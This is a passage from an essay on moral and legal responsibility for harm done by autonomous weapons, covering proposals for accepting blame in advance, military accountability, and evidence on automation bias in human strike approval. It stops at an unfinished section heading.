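After the attack on the bus, an inquiry might find that a contractor had labelled some training pictures badly, a testing team had skipped rainy days, a procurement official had shortened the trials, and Pryce hadn't checked the timetable. Each could blame the others. In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands. It differs from a responsibility gap because several people did something wrong, and better records or a more determined investigator might identify them. The two are easy to confuse because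 in both cases an investigation may end without a culprit.

Responsibility is harder to assign when each fault is tiny. Suppose twenty people each skip a small check, and each omission raises the weapon's error rate by 0.2 percentage points. Together they raise it by 4 points, from 1 per cent of attacks to 5 per cent. It would be unfair to blame any one of them for nine deaths as if he had caused them alone, but it would be strange to say that nobody was responsible.

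Seumas Miller's answer is joint responsibility. In his example of a drone strike, a soldier reports a man laying a roadside bomb, analysts confirm this from video, a commander gives the order and an operator fires. Each is responsible for their own part and, jointly with the others, for the killing. Miller extends this to the designers, manufacturers and operators of an autonomous weapon who knew that it was unpredictable.

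Miller's account doesn't extend perfectly to Pryce's case. On that account, people act jointly when each does his part to achieve an end they share. The drone crew shared the end of killing the bomber, but nobody who worked on Pryce's drone had the end of killing bus passengers. They are connected to those deaths by the risk they knew about, so their responsibility rests more on shared knowledge than on shared action. Miller's practical suggestion avoids this problem. He says institutions can close some gaps by redesigning people's roles in advance to create new responsibilities. For example, an army could make one officer responsible for the total error rate, and that officer would then be at fault for not adding up the twenty small omissions.

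People may also see a gap because they want to punish someone and can't find anyone who deserves it. Danaher (2016) calls this a retribution gap in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*. People who suffer harm tend to look for a culpable wrongdoer, and many philosophers think they are right to. Danaher argues that as robots cause more of the harm, people will more often fail to find one, because robots don't meet the conditions for blame and there may be no suitable human either. He thinks this gap is much harder to close than gaps in legal liability. That seems plausible, since a government can compensate victims without finding anyone who deserves punishment.

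A wish to punish doesn't prove that anyone did wrong. The families of people killed when a bridge collapses in a flood may be furious even if the engineers did everything properly. *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)* (2020) goes further and argues that the retributive intuitions behind Danaher's gap come from a source that gives us no reason to trust them. Even if that argument succeeds, people will probably still want to punish someone, and they may blame whoever is easiest to find, which after a strike by an autonomous weapon could well be the officer named on the form.

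### What a named approver can answer

Naming an approver is a good response to the complaint that nobody will answer for the strike. Pryce can give the relatives the reasons Sparrow says they are owed, such as why she chose that road and why she thought the error rate was acceptable. She can't explain why the software classified the bus as a troop carrier, but her answers could help an inquiry trace who else was at fault.

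Sparrow considered a stronger form of approval, in which a person approves every decision to use lethal force. He thought this would avoid the problem, but only for a while. Battles would become too fast for human decisions, enemies would attack the radio links, and once one country stopped requiring approval, others would have a powerful incentive to follow. He also asked whether we could still hold a pilot responsible if she approved a target because an AI had wrongly marked it as hostile on her display.

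Naming an accountable officer doesn't close the gap when that officer was careful. Suppose Pryce had closed the road and checked the test results, which were excellent, and the weapon then bombed surrendering soldiers for reasons nobody could have foreseen. Her signature can't make her guilty of something that wasn't her fault. Sparrow's argument ends in a dilemma, because punishing the officer would be unfair to her and not punishing her would fail the people who died. She might have agreed beforehand to take the blame whatever happened, but that wouldn't settle whether punishing her is fair.

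For a weapon with fixed software, a narrow task and a measured error rate, deaths like these should be rare, and Simpson and Müller give a reasonable account of when an army may risk them. But if a machine could change its own ends, no test could show an officer what ends it would have next week. The officer would be to blame for approving it at all, so there would be no responsibility gap, and Sparrow would still be right that nobody should use it. Miller similarly denies that there is a moral gap but thinks governments should prohibit weapons that no person can override once they are active.

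## Accepting responsibility in advance

Some philosophers think an officer can make herself responsible for harm she couldn't have foreseen, if she accepts that responsibility before anyone switches the weapon on. If they are right, her signature could both record who made the decision and make her the responsible person whom Sparrow thought would be missing.

### The blank check

Champagne and Tonkens (2013), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, accept most of Sparrow's argument. They agree with him that blaming the programmers would be unfair and blaming the machine pointless. But they think he overlooked the possibility that someone might volunteer. They call this "blank check" responsibility, and it works as follows:

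1. The decision to deploy such machines belongs to someone very senior, such as a president or a general.
2. That person knows that the machines make their own decisions and may do something immoral.
3. She agrees, publicly and beforehand, to take the blame or the praise for whatever they do. Nobody may force her to agree.
4. If the machines commit an atrocity, the authorities may punish her, for example with loss of rank, a fine or prison.
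5. If nobody suitable will agree, nobody should deploy the machines.

The signer needs no connection to the atrocity other than the agreement. Champagne and Tonkens compare this agreement to the way people make the word "chair" stand for chairs. The link exists because people have agreed on it, and a detective couldn't discover it by examining the evidence.

If a superior forces someone to sign, the superior arguably becomes responsible instead. Lower-ranking officers could also record whether they are willing to use the machines and share the responsibility. Yet Champagne and Tonkens make acceptance a "nonnegotiable condition" of high office, which is hard to reconcile with free consent. They answer that a president can hold office and still avoid the burden by never using the machines. That choice is much less free if the enemy's machines are already attacking.

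Champagne and Tonkens don't endorse such weapons, and they expect the burden of accepting responsibility to discourage their use. They suggest asking serving officers whether they would sign, and think the answers might be enough to stop development. They consider the objection that a country would punish one signer and then find another, and reply that each public punishment should make the next candidate more reluctant. That is plausible for a cautious general, but less so for an ambitious one who thinks an atrocity is unlikely.

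They intend the blank check only for machines that choose their own goals. They thought people could be responsible in the usual way for every military robot that existed when they wrote, and would presumably say the same of Major Pryce's drone. An army could still apply the idea to weapons like hers.

### The moral gambit

Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard made a similar proposal in 2022, which they call a "moral gambit". According to Chomanski's *A Moral Bind?* (2023), they want responsibility to be "meaningful", which means it has to fall fairly on individuals who played a key part in what the weapon did. They object that Champagne and Tonkens's proposal makes people responsible only in name, because of the office those people hold.

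Nobody can foresee everything that a weapon will do if it adapts to its surroundings. Taddeo and Blanchard therefore ask the people who design, build or deploy such a weapon to learn as much as they can about it and the place where it will be used, and to limit what could go wrong. If these people go ahead knowing that some outcomes remain unpredictable, they accept responsibility for those outcomes too, while hoping that nothing bad happens. They have to accept it voluntarily, so unlike the blank check, it can't come automatically with a job.

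The armed forces have duties in return. They should buy systems that people can interpret, test how predictable those systems are, and train the people who decide on their use. Decision-makers should see how the weapon was developed and use it only when it is necessary and the benefits justify the risks. Afterwards, the armed forces should identify mistakes and provide remedies. Regular ethics audits would cover the weapon and how the military buys and uses it.

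Taddeo and Blanchard would permit the gambit only for weapons that aren't meant to kill or permanently injure people, such as one that disables empty vehicles. With a lethal weapon, they argue, the officer would be gambling with other people's lives. Civilians are immune from attack. Soldiers may have given up their right not to be killed, but only on the understanding that the enemy will kill them intentionally. Pryce therefore couldn't take the gambit for a drone that kills the crews of armoured vehicles.

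The argument about soldiers seems too strong, because artillery also kills soldiers nobody aimed at, and few people think this wrongs them in a special way. The duty of distinction also doesn't rule out every weapon that sometimes hits civilians by mistake. But Taddeo and Blanchard are right that the officer, though she can accept consequences for herself, can't accept the danger on behalf of the people underneath the weapon.

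### What consent can create

Both proposals assume that people can become responsible by agreeing to be. This is clearly true for some kinds of responsibility. A mother who guarantees her son's mortgage owes the bank money if he stops paying. Champagne and Tonkens (2023), in *A Comparative Defense of Self-initiated Prospective Moral Answerability for Autonomous Robot harm*, use parents who vouch for a mortgage as an example of the practice they have in mind. But if the son gambles his salary away, his mother owes the debt without having done anything wrong, and we don't blame her for his gambling.

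Suppose a lieutenant shoots a prisoner, and a colonel who runs a distant supply depot and has never met the lieutenant volunteers to go to prison for it. The colonel's offer may be noble or a little disturbed, but a court that accepted it would be punishing an innocent man. Champagne and Tonkens agree. They call people who volunteer after the event martyrs, and think a decent community should turn them away, perhaps offering them counselling or a medal.

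They think it is different if the offer comes first and nobody can switch on the robot without it. The signer then helped make the harm possible, so she isn't a bystander. Suppose the army doesn't post anyone to a prison camp until a colonel has vouched for him and promised to share any punishment, and Brandt does this for Hale after reading a spotless record. Without Brandt's signature, Hale would never have met the prisoner. Brandt should now explain why he vouched for Hale, and he may owe the family an apology, but he still isn't guilty of murder. If the record had described two earlier beatings, he would be to blame for signing, even if he had promised nothing.

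The philosopher Maximilian Kiener objects to the blank check. In a passage that Champagne and Tonkens quote, he writes that for a faultless person "a mere declaration to accept blame cannot make a difference". They reply that indirect fault is enough if the person has consented to it, especially when there is no other fault. This is hard to accept, because the absence of a guilty person is the problem they set out to solve, so it can't also be a reason to treat a careful person as guilty.

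Their other comparisons also support something weaker than blame. They point out that participants in medical research take on some responsibility when they give informed consent. But a patient who agrees to a risky treatment accepts a danger to himself, while Pryce's drone endangers other people. They also mention a ship's captain, who accepts blame for her officers' actions as part of the job. It can be fair for a navy to remove a captain after a collision that happened while she was asleep, because she knew the terms when she took command. But before sending her to prison, a court should need evidence that she trained the crew badly or ignored a warning.

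Consent can, however, create duties to explain what happened, investigate it, apologise and see that the victims receive compensation. The bus passengers' families would then have a claim on a particular person and wouldn't depend on her goodwill. Few officers could afford to compensate nine families, so the state would have to guarantee the money.

Someone who neglects these duties is at fault in the ordinary way. If Pryce had promised to review the video of every attack within a day but failed to, and the drone then hit a second bus for the same reason it hit the first, she would be partly to blame for the second set of deaths. A promise can therefore lead to blame indirectly, by creating a duty that the person then fails to carry out.

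Kiener thinks people can make themselves answerable in this way even after the harm has occurred. Kiener (2025) defends "strict" answerability, which doesn't depend on fault, partly through a puzzle about a lorry driver. In Bernard Williams's well-known example, a lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. Most of us would think badly of him if he pointed out that it wasn't his fault and drove off. In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener also argues that AI produces an abundance of responsibility, not a gap. That fits the attack on the bus, where the contractor, the testers, the procurement official and Pryce could all owe the families an answer.

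Some people may have such duties without agreeing to them. Goetze (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, argues that computing professionals must take responsibility for harm done by the autonomous systems they design, even if they aren't blameworthy, because of their special connection to those systems. If this is right, a designer couldn't escape the duty by refusing to sign. A signature would mainly make clear who has the duty and what it includes.

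### Would armed forces enforce the promise?

Bartlomiej Chomanski, a philosopher at Adam Mickiewicz University in Poznań, published a reply to Taddeo and Blanchard in 2023. He accepts for the sake of argument that the gambit should cover only non-lethal weapons, and asks what would happen if a real military adopted it. He thinks the same doubts apply to the blank check.

In Chomanski's example, a senior officer called Jay accepts responsibility in advance for a weapon that then does serious damage. Chomanski argues that Jay should face legal or professional consequences unless there is an excellent reason to spare him. Otherwise his acceptance of responsibility would mean little. But the Pentagon punished nobody for the Kabul drone strike of 2021, despite worldwide attention. Chomanski infers that it would be even less likely to punish anyone for lesser damage that few people hear about.

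Chomanski blames incentives for this. He cites a 2014 Amnesty International report, which found that US military justice relied heavily on soldiers' own accounts. Commanders decided whether a case went to trial, even though an investigation might expose their own mistakes. Outside pressure is also weak, since voters and politicians know little about military operations and, as of 2010, only ten reporters covered the Pentagon full-time. If officers can take the gambit without being punished when it fails, Chomanski expects them to use autonomous weapons too often.

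Part of the Amnesty description is now out of date. Since the end of 2023, independent military prosecutors have decided whether to bring charges for murder, manslaughter and some other serious crimes in the US armed forces. Commanders still normally decide on dereliction of duty, which is the more likely charge against someone who signs carelessly. The record is also more mixed than the Kabul case suggests, because the US disciplined four airmen after Zabul and 16 people after Kunduz. The dead in those cases were mostly American soldiers or the staff and patients of a well-known charity. An army may enforce a promise only when the victims have influential people to speak for them.

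DKI APCSS similarly attributes any accountability gap to "deliberate or negligent institutional choice" rather than to the technology. If so, a form won't close the gap in a military that has chosen not to investigate.

Chomanski also argues that the gambit could do harm even if the safeguards worked. He compares an officer to an official at the US Food and Drug Administration, who gets blamed for approving a dangerous drug but rarely for delaying a good one. In the early 1980s, the agency's reviewers were ready to recommend approval of genetically engineered insulin after four months, when the average review took more than two and a half years. The head of the team later recalled that his supervisor agreed the drug was safe and effective but refused to sign because a quick approval would look bad if anything went wrong.

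In a similar example from Chomanski, a commander called Kay could use an autonomous weapon where the expected benefits clearly outweigh the risks, but an ethics audit of the weapon isn't quite finished. She waits, because she would be blamed for acting too soon if the weapon failed, while nobody would blame her for the people it might have saved.

Chomanski's military evidence comes from United Nations peacekeeping. After Bosnian Serb forces murdered about 8,000 Muslim men and boys near Srebrenica in 1995, even though peacekeepers were nearby, the UN gave most missions permission to use force to protect civilians. Twenty years later, two international lawyers wrote that the missions hardly ever used force for this purpose, and that peacekeepers feared being penalized for acting more than for failing to act. Chomanski admits that there were other reasons, such as orders from national capitals.

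Accepting blame in advance for every accident would probably make officers even more cautious than ordinary approval does. An officer who would be punished only for carelessness can protect herself by being careful. If she must take the blame for every accident, care still reduces her risk, but she can remove it only by refusing to sign. She would also suffer the consequences of a failure, while other people would receive most of the benefit of a success.

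Chomanski's two predictions could both be true of the same army, though not of the same case. Officers might be too cautious near their own troops, where mistakes get investigated, and too willing to take risks in a remote valley. He says that before deciding whether to abandon the gambit, we have to decide how to weigh the harm from using a weapon when we shouldn't against the harm from failing to use it when we should.

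### How a promise differs from a commander's initials

When Captain Okafor initialed the strike, she accepted responsibility for one bomb on one hut within the next few minutes, and she could find out roughly how much danger her platoon was in. A general who accepts responsibility in advance for whatever the machines do, wherever they go, has no one who can tell her how likely a disaster is or how large it could be.

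Pryce's form is somewhere between the two, since it limits the drone's area, time and number of attacks. The limit of five attacks is especially useful because it doesn't depend on the error rate being correct. A drone with a hidden fault that makes it get every target wrong can make only five mistakes. But if a general has signed for 200 drones with the same fault, at five attacks each they could make 1,000 mistakes before anyone understands what is happening.

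Engineers should test the boundary and the cut-off separately from the target-recognition software, so that one fault is less likely to make both fail. If the drone still leaves the road, Pryce never accepted that risk, and whoever certified the boundary should have to explain the failure.

She also needs an error rate measured in conditions like those on her road. Suppose testers run 300 realistic trials in which soldiers surrender to the drone, and it never attacks them. If the true rate of such attacks were 1 per cent, the testers would have only about a 5 per cent chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of seeing none, so they can be fairly confident that the rate is below 1 per cent. To be as confident that it is below one in a thousand, the threshold for danger close, they would need about 3,000 trials without a failure. They would still not know what the drone does in situations that nobody thought to test.

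Her acceptance should also lapse when the facts change, as Okafor's would have. The form should go back to Pryce if the software is updated or a bus route reopens. If she can't recall the drone, she should let it operate only for as long as her information about the road is likely to stay accurate.

With these limits, Pryce could accept a risk nearly as well defined as Okafor's. But Okafor accepted hers on behalf of soldiers under her command, and Pryce has no such authority over the passengers on the bus. She can promise to answer to their families, but she still has to show that putting them in danger was right.

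## When the approver cannot really judge

Major Pryce could spend an afternoon on her test report before signing it. An officer who approves targets as software proposes them may have less than a minute for each one, and it is already labeled hostile on the screen. That officer could be the named approver of a hundred strikes without having judged any of them. Evidence on whether such officers exercise judgment comes from accidents, experiments and wartime reports, and it is mixed.

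### Two friendly aircraft in 2003

The Patriot is a US Army system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries destroyed a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist who had worked on the system since the late 1970s, explains in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that the Patriot has two modes. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

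The Army took the Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there was no friendly air traffic to misidentify. At first the Army told Patriot units not to use this mode. But after the Patriot seemed to do well against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991, the Army came to rely on the automatic mode.

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, the Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew's radar display showed it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, heading straight for them. The system sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically but got no answer. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they launched.

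The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) lists many causes found by the British inquiry. The Tornado's transponder had a fault that its crew didn't know about, probably a power failure. The Patriot's definition of an anti-radiation missile was broad enough to fit a descending Tornado because it covered types from all over the world, not just those Iraq was known to have. The battery hadn't loaded one set of identification codes. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew couldn't see the wider picture of the airspace. The Army had trained crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, and had given them little practice at spotting false alarms. If this crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

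Hawley blames over-reliance on automation for both accidents, but according to the inquiry, the crew in this one decided to fire. Their approval added little, because nearly everything they knew about the target came from the system that had misidentified it.

Commanders then tried to add a human check by leaving batteries in automatic mode but putting the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. On 2 April, radar interference near Karbala produced a false missile track. By Hawley's account, an officer at the battalion command post ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare them. The officer didn't know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode, and the first ready launcher fired. The interceptor hit the F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

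In its summary, Central Command reported instead that the command centre had ordered the launch of two missiles, according to the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). If that is correct, someone approved the strike because of a false belief, whereas on Hawley's account the officer approved it without realising that the order was an approval.

Central Command's summary also helps explain why everyone was so confident. Two batteries and the command centre all reported a missile, and each report seemed to confirm the others. Suppose, for illustration, that each battery has a 1 in 1,000 chance of mistaking a given aircraft for a missile. If their errors are independent, the chance that both make the mistake is one in a million. If the same interference fools both, the chance could be close to 1 in 1,000. A second report is therefore much weaker evidence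 when it shares a source of error with the first.

The crews also had to find a few enemy missiles in a sky full of friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles amid some 41,000 coalition sorties. Hawley (2007) points out in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* that two of the 11 engagements by US Patriot units, or 18 per cent, were against friendly aircraft. Those two mistakes amount to about one in every 20,500 sorties. A crew who knew only how rarely the system misidentified an aircraft would have trusted its warnings far too much.

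The board concluded that the Patriot's largely automatic procedures suited heavy missile attacks better than the war the crews were fighting, and recommended giving operators more control. The Army's inquiry criticised training that relied on "rote drills" and called the Patriot "too lethal" for crews with so little training. Hawley warned about over-reliance on automation in a 1992 paper. He now thinks that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated, even with "a warm body" at the controls.

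These accidents show that an approval can fail in this way, but not how often it does, because nobody holds an inquiry when an operator correctly overrules a false alarm.

### What the experiments measure

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested how readily people follow a machine's advice. They asked 9,016 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to look at a picture with some or all of the aircraft's features obscured. After they answered, most received advice from an AI or a human analyst. The advice was right or wrong at random, and the experimenters described the adviser as either thoroughly tested or still in training. Participants could then change their answer.

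Participants changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, the rate varied with how much people already knew about AI and had used it. It was 20 per cent for people with the least background, rose to a peak of 25 per cent, then fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn infer that people with a little knowledge of AI become overconfident in it, and that they learn its limits as they come to know more. People who had done badly in the practice rounds also changed their answers more often.

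But these percentages include changes from wrong answers to right ones as well as from right to wrong, so the fall to 16 per cent could mean that experts resisted bad advice, ignored good advice, or did some of each. The participants were also civilians identifying pictures in a survey, where no lives depended on their answers.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) used a similar task to compare 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. The cadets, who took part in May 2025, were less than half as likely to follow mistaken AI advice and scored nearly twice as high on knowledge of AI, according to Defense One (2026). This is encouraging, but it is hard to know how much of the difference came from training, because the academy selects its cadets carefully and had made AI a special theme that year. The public had also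 answered about two years earlier, before many people had much experience with AI.

A larger experiment, *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, came closer to real strike approvals by testing 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a close copy of a decision-support system used for targeting. Its abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong evidence of algorithm aversion, a tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is good. The aversion was greatest when a strike risked heavy collateral damage, and it was weaker when the software had features that explained its advice.

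Participants were more willing to approve a strike when a human intelligence officer had supplied the information, according to the researchers' 2026 account for the Carnegie Endowment, which appears to describe the same research. They found no evidence of automation bias, but they warn against relying too much on a single study.

An approver can refuse many strikes without judging them carefully. Suppose software proposes 100 targets, ten of them wrong. One officer distrusts the software and refuses 30 proposals at random. On average, he stops three wrong strikes and 27 right ones. A second officer studies the pictures and refuses ten proposals, eight of them wrong. The first officer is much more averse to the algorithm, but only the second is exercising judgment. Similarly, an explanation that makes officers more willing to approve strikes is an improvement only if it doesn't also persuade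 them to accept wrong targets.

Advice from software may also change how responsible people feel. In a 2025 study by Adriana Salatino and colleagues, working with Belgium's Royal Military Academy, cadets played drone operators and decided whether to attack when there was a risk of collateral damage. Sometimes an aggressive AI advised them and sometimes a cautious one did, and the advice influenced their decisions in the morally difficult cases. The cadets said they felt less responsible when an AI was helping them. That is a worry if people who feel less responsible also check less, but the study didn't establish that they do.

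In *Conscientious Centaurs* (Alexander, 2025), a US Navy officer argues that people who deploy autonomous weapons may instead feel morally responsible for what the weapons do, much as a commander feels responsible for the Marines she sends out. If a weapon kills civilians, its operator could suffer moral injury, which is lasting guilt or shame after taking part in something that violates one's moral beliefs. His argument is theoretical, and he says there has been little research on the question.

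### Lavender, Ukraine and the Lantos hearing

The best-known allegation that human approval was only a formality concerns Lavender, an Israeli program used in Gaza. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham, citing six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers, reported in +972 Magazine and Local Call that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. The six said that early in the war officers often spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a strike, mostly to check that the person was a man, even though they knew the program was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases.

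The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or to predict whether a person was a militant. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence sources, and said analysts had to verify independently that each target was lawful.

At 20 seconds each, one person could review 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. Not every name became a target, so this isn't an estimate of time actually spent. Checking that a target is male can catch only one kind of error. If Lavender confused a militant with another man of the same name, the check would never catch the mistake.

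Outsiders can't verify the 20-second figure, and the six officers may not have seen how every unit worked. But the military's denial doesn't disprove the allegation, because officers under pressure can skip an independent check even if the rules require it. The allegation is also consistent with the results of the experiment on Israeli personnel. Abraham's sources said the army had approved the use of Lavender's lists without requiring officers to examine why the program had chosen each person. If so, the officers may have checked only briefly because their superiors had decided that was enough, and not because they were biased in favour of the machine.

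In Ukraine, an AI platform called Avengers analyses drone and camera footage and can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week, according to an opinion article in The Cipher Brief. People still validate the targets, and Ukrainian officials say the software filters information for them and doesn't replace their judgment. The article warns that exhausted analysts might "rubber-stamp" what the software finds, but gives no data on how long their reviews take.

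We can't conclude much from the number of assets without knowing the number of analysts. Ten analysts each working 60 hours a week would have three minutes per asset, while fifty would have 15 minutes. Many detections may also be repeat sightings of the same vehicle, or things nobody intends to attack.

Faster software can give people more time to check each target, or it can be a reason to employ fewer people. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, wrote in March 2026 that humans would always decide what to shoot, while AI could cut work that took hours or days to seconds. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) quotes him and describes an Army exercise in which 20 people using the Maven system did targeting work that had taken 2,000 people in 2003. If they handled as many targets, each person was responsible for 100 times as many as before. Whether they could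 still judge each target depends on which work the software took over and how well it did that work.

Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told the US House of Representatives' Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission on 16 September 2026 that the person making the final decision often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge the software. She said that AI had cut some decisions in Ukraine from hours to minutes. Military Times quotes her as saying, "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control". Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA warned the commission that it can be hard to establish afterwards whether anyone really exercised judgment before a strike.

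The commission opened the hearing with the case of Nick Ellison, an American squad leader who saw two young men firing a machine gun from a car in Kirkuk in 2004. He made eye contact with one of them, saw panic and told his soldiers to hold their fire. The men were celebrating their brother's wedding. Software that recognised only a vehicle and a machine gun might have reported a valid target, and an officer who saw only that report would have had little reason to refuse the strike.

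The witnesses gave reasons for concern but few measurements of how often approvals fail. Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment questioned how much data the Pentagon was collecting on whether its thousands of strikes hit the right targets. He also noted that AI can help people check intelligence and notice changes in images, so removing the software wouldn't necessarily make approvals more careful.

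### Thirty seconds for each target

Suppose, using invented figures, that an officer reviews 120 proposals an hour, which gives her 30 seconds for each. If five per cent are wrong, she sees six wrong proposals an hour. She catches half of them, and the other three go ahead under her name. Over an eight-hour shift, she approves 24 wrong strikes.

Her record would still look good. If she refuses only the three errors she catches, which are half the total, she approves 117 strikes an hour, and about 97 per cent of them are right. A colleague who approves everything without looking would be right 95 per cent of the time. Investigators might not notice a difference of two percentage points unless they found out what every strike had hit.

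A better test would be to plant known errors among the proposals in an exercise and count how many each officer catches. Airports similarly insert false images of weapons into the X-ray pictures that security staff examine. The test would have to run at the normal pace for a full shift, because an officer who finds eight errors out of ten on a quiet morning may find far fewer after six hours of correct proposals. Mysyshyn recommended to the commission that testing include realistic time pressure and check whether operators can interrupt the system.

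### The moral crumple zone

If one of the three wrong strikes kills a family, investigators will find the officer's name first. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that in a highly automated system, the nearest human can take the blame for a failure they barely controlled, which protects the reputation of the technology and its builders.

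One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A light on the control panel went out when the system signalled a valve to close, so the operators thought the valve had closed, but it was stuck open. Many people blamed the operators for misunderstanding what was happening. She argues that such accounts give too little weight to the design of the controls and the way the operators had to work.

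An approval form could make it more likely that a soldier is blamed for a strike he could not really judge. An opinion article in The Jerusalem Post compares a soldier who supervises five drones and approves each strike with one who does the same for 50 or 100. The second soldier's role is largely symbolic, but the records would show an approval from each of them. The army may have added the second soldier in good faith, as a safeguard, but anyone who wanted someone to blame could still point to his approval.

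But the Patriot crews mostly escaped blame. Investigators found no negligence by the crew that shot down the Tornado, and nobody faced charges or discipline, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). After the F/A-18 accident, Central Command also decided against disciplinary action. White's father, a former combat pilot, told reporters he didn't hold the young soldiers responsible. Hawley says an Army board did recommend a formal reprimand for the officer at the command post, for failing to abort the missile after launch. He thought the reprimand was unwarranted and that the board was judging the evidence with hindsight.

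Hawley traced the operators' mistakes to decisions that software engineers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier. As far as is publicly known, none of these people were penalized after the crews were cleared. One danger is that the operator takes all the blame, and another is that investigators rightly excuse her and then stop looking for anyone else responsible.

An approver who cannot really judge can still be partly to blame. An officer who never objects to reviewing 120 proposals an hour shares the blame with whoever set that pace, as does the colonel who had twenty minutes for thirty strike folders.

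### Whether judgment can be restored

One reply is that these are failures of particular armies, and that training, a lower workload and a protected right to refuse would let people judge again. Of the three, training has the best evidence, though it is mixed. The West Point cadets followed bad advice less often than the public did. In Horowitz and Kahn's survey, among people with little confidence in their own ability, accuracy in using AI advice rose from about 50 per cent to nearly 70 per cent with greater knowledge of AI.

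After 2003 the Army taught Patriot crews to question the system's identifications and added incidents like the two accidents to their training, but Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar errors still occurred in operational tests, particularly when events departed from the script. The Army hadn't made the training much longer, and it moved people to other jobs before they became really proficient. A general described the job to Hawley as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Classroom teaching can't shorten the waiting, and Hawley doubts that people can stay alert for hours while almost nothing happens.

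Limiting each officer's workload could help. Suppose the officer with 120 proposals an hour gets two colleagues, so each of them reviews 40 and has 90 seconds per target. If the extra time lets them catch 80 per cent of the errors, they will together approve 6 × 0.2 = 1.2 wrong strikes an hour, compared with three before. These figures are also invented, and the benefit depends on whether the officers can use the extra minute to learn more about the target. Ninety seconds with the same blurred picture may be no better than 30. The extra time helps much more if an officer can request another camera angle or call a unit nearby.

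It is also sometimes impossible to give the approver more time. After the F/A-18 accident, the Air Force stopped Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. No Patriots were launched again in that phase of the war, but there were also no more ballistic missiles to intercept. Hawley points out that such missiles often arrive too quickly for anyone to ask permission. A minute's delay would probably have saved the Tornado, but if the target had been a real anti-radiation missile, the same delay might have killed the Patriot's crew. This danger is a stronger reason to act quickly against missiles than against buildings that will still be there in an hour.

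Training and time achieve little if officers suffer for saying no. War on the Rocks (2026) argues that doctrine, commanders' attitudes and how armies evaluate people determine whether judgment is treated as a duty or an obstacle. A protected right to refuse would let an officer reject a target because she hadn't had time to check it, without harming her career.

There seems to be no direct evidence on how such a right would affect strike approvals, but experiments by the psychologist Stanley Milgram in the 1960s offer a hint. Milgram told volunteers to give another person what they believed were increasingly severe electric shocks. In a standard version, 26 out of 40 went all the way to the maximum. When two other participants, who were secretly working for Milgram, refused to continue, only 4 out of 40 volunteers went that far. People may find it easier to refuse if they have seen others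 do so safely. But Milgram's volunteers didn't risk a court-martial by refusing, and none of them thought that stopping might leave a platoon under fire.

An army could make the right to refuse more than a formality by counting refusals, checking whether they were justified, and looking into units where nobody ever refuses. A refused proposal should go back to the analysts with the officer's question attached, and the target should stay off the list until someone has answered it. If the proposal instead goes to a colleague who approves faster, the strike will go ahead under that colleague's name.

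## Meaningful human control, and what governments now require

Campaigners saw early on that a person could press the button without really deciding anything. In April 2013 Article 36, a small British campaign group, published a paper on its government's policy towards autonomous weapons. Ministers had promised that people would always control British weapons, but Article 36 argued that the promise meant little until they explained what sort of control this would be. It asked them to commit to "meaningful human control" over individual attacks, and to support a treaty banning weapons that attack without it.

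That November the group told diplomats that, for such control, the people planning an attack should know the area, the aim of the mission, the likely effects of the weapon, and why the target was proposed. It also said that a person should have to act to start the attack, so that it can't begin merely because nobody objected. Those who weigh the information and carry out the attack should be accountable for the result.

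By this standard, an officer who spends 20 seconds checking that a target is male has taken the required action but lacks most of the required information. Article 36's *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024) welcomed a draft United Nations text that also covered weapons needing "only nominal human input" once active. Under that wording, a weapon would still count as autonomous if its operators pressed a confirm button by reflex.

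The meaning of "individual attack" is less clear. If Major Pryce's drone destroys five vehicles in two hours, the strikes may count as one attack that she approved, or as five that she did not approve individually. Article 36's demand comes close to requiring a person to approve each strike only if each strike counts as a separate attack.

### Tracking and tracing

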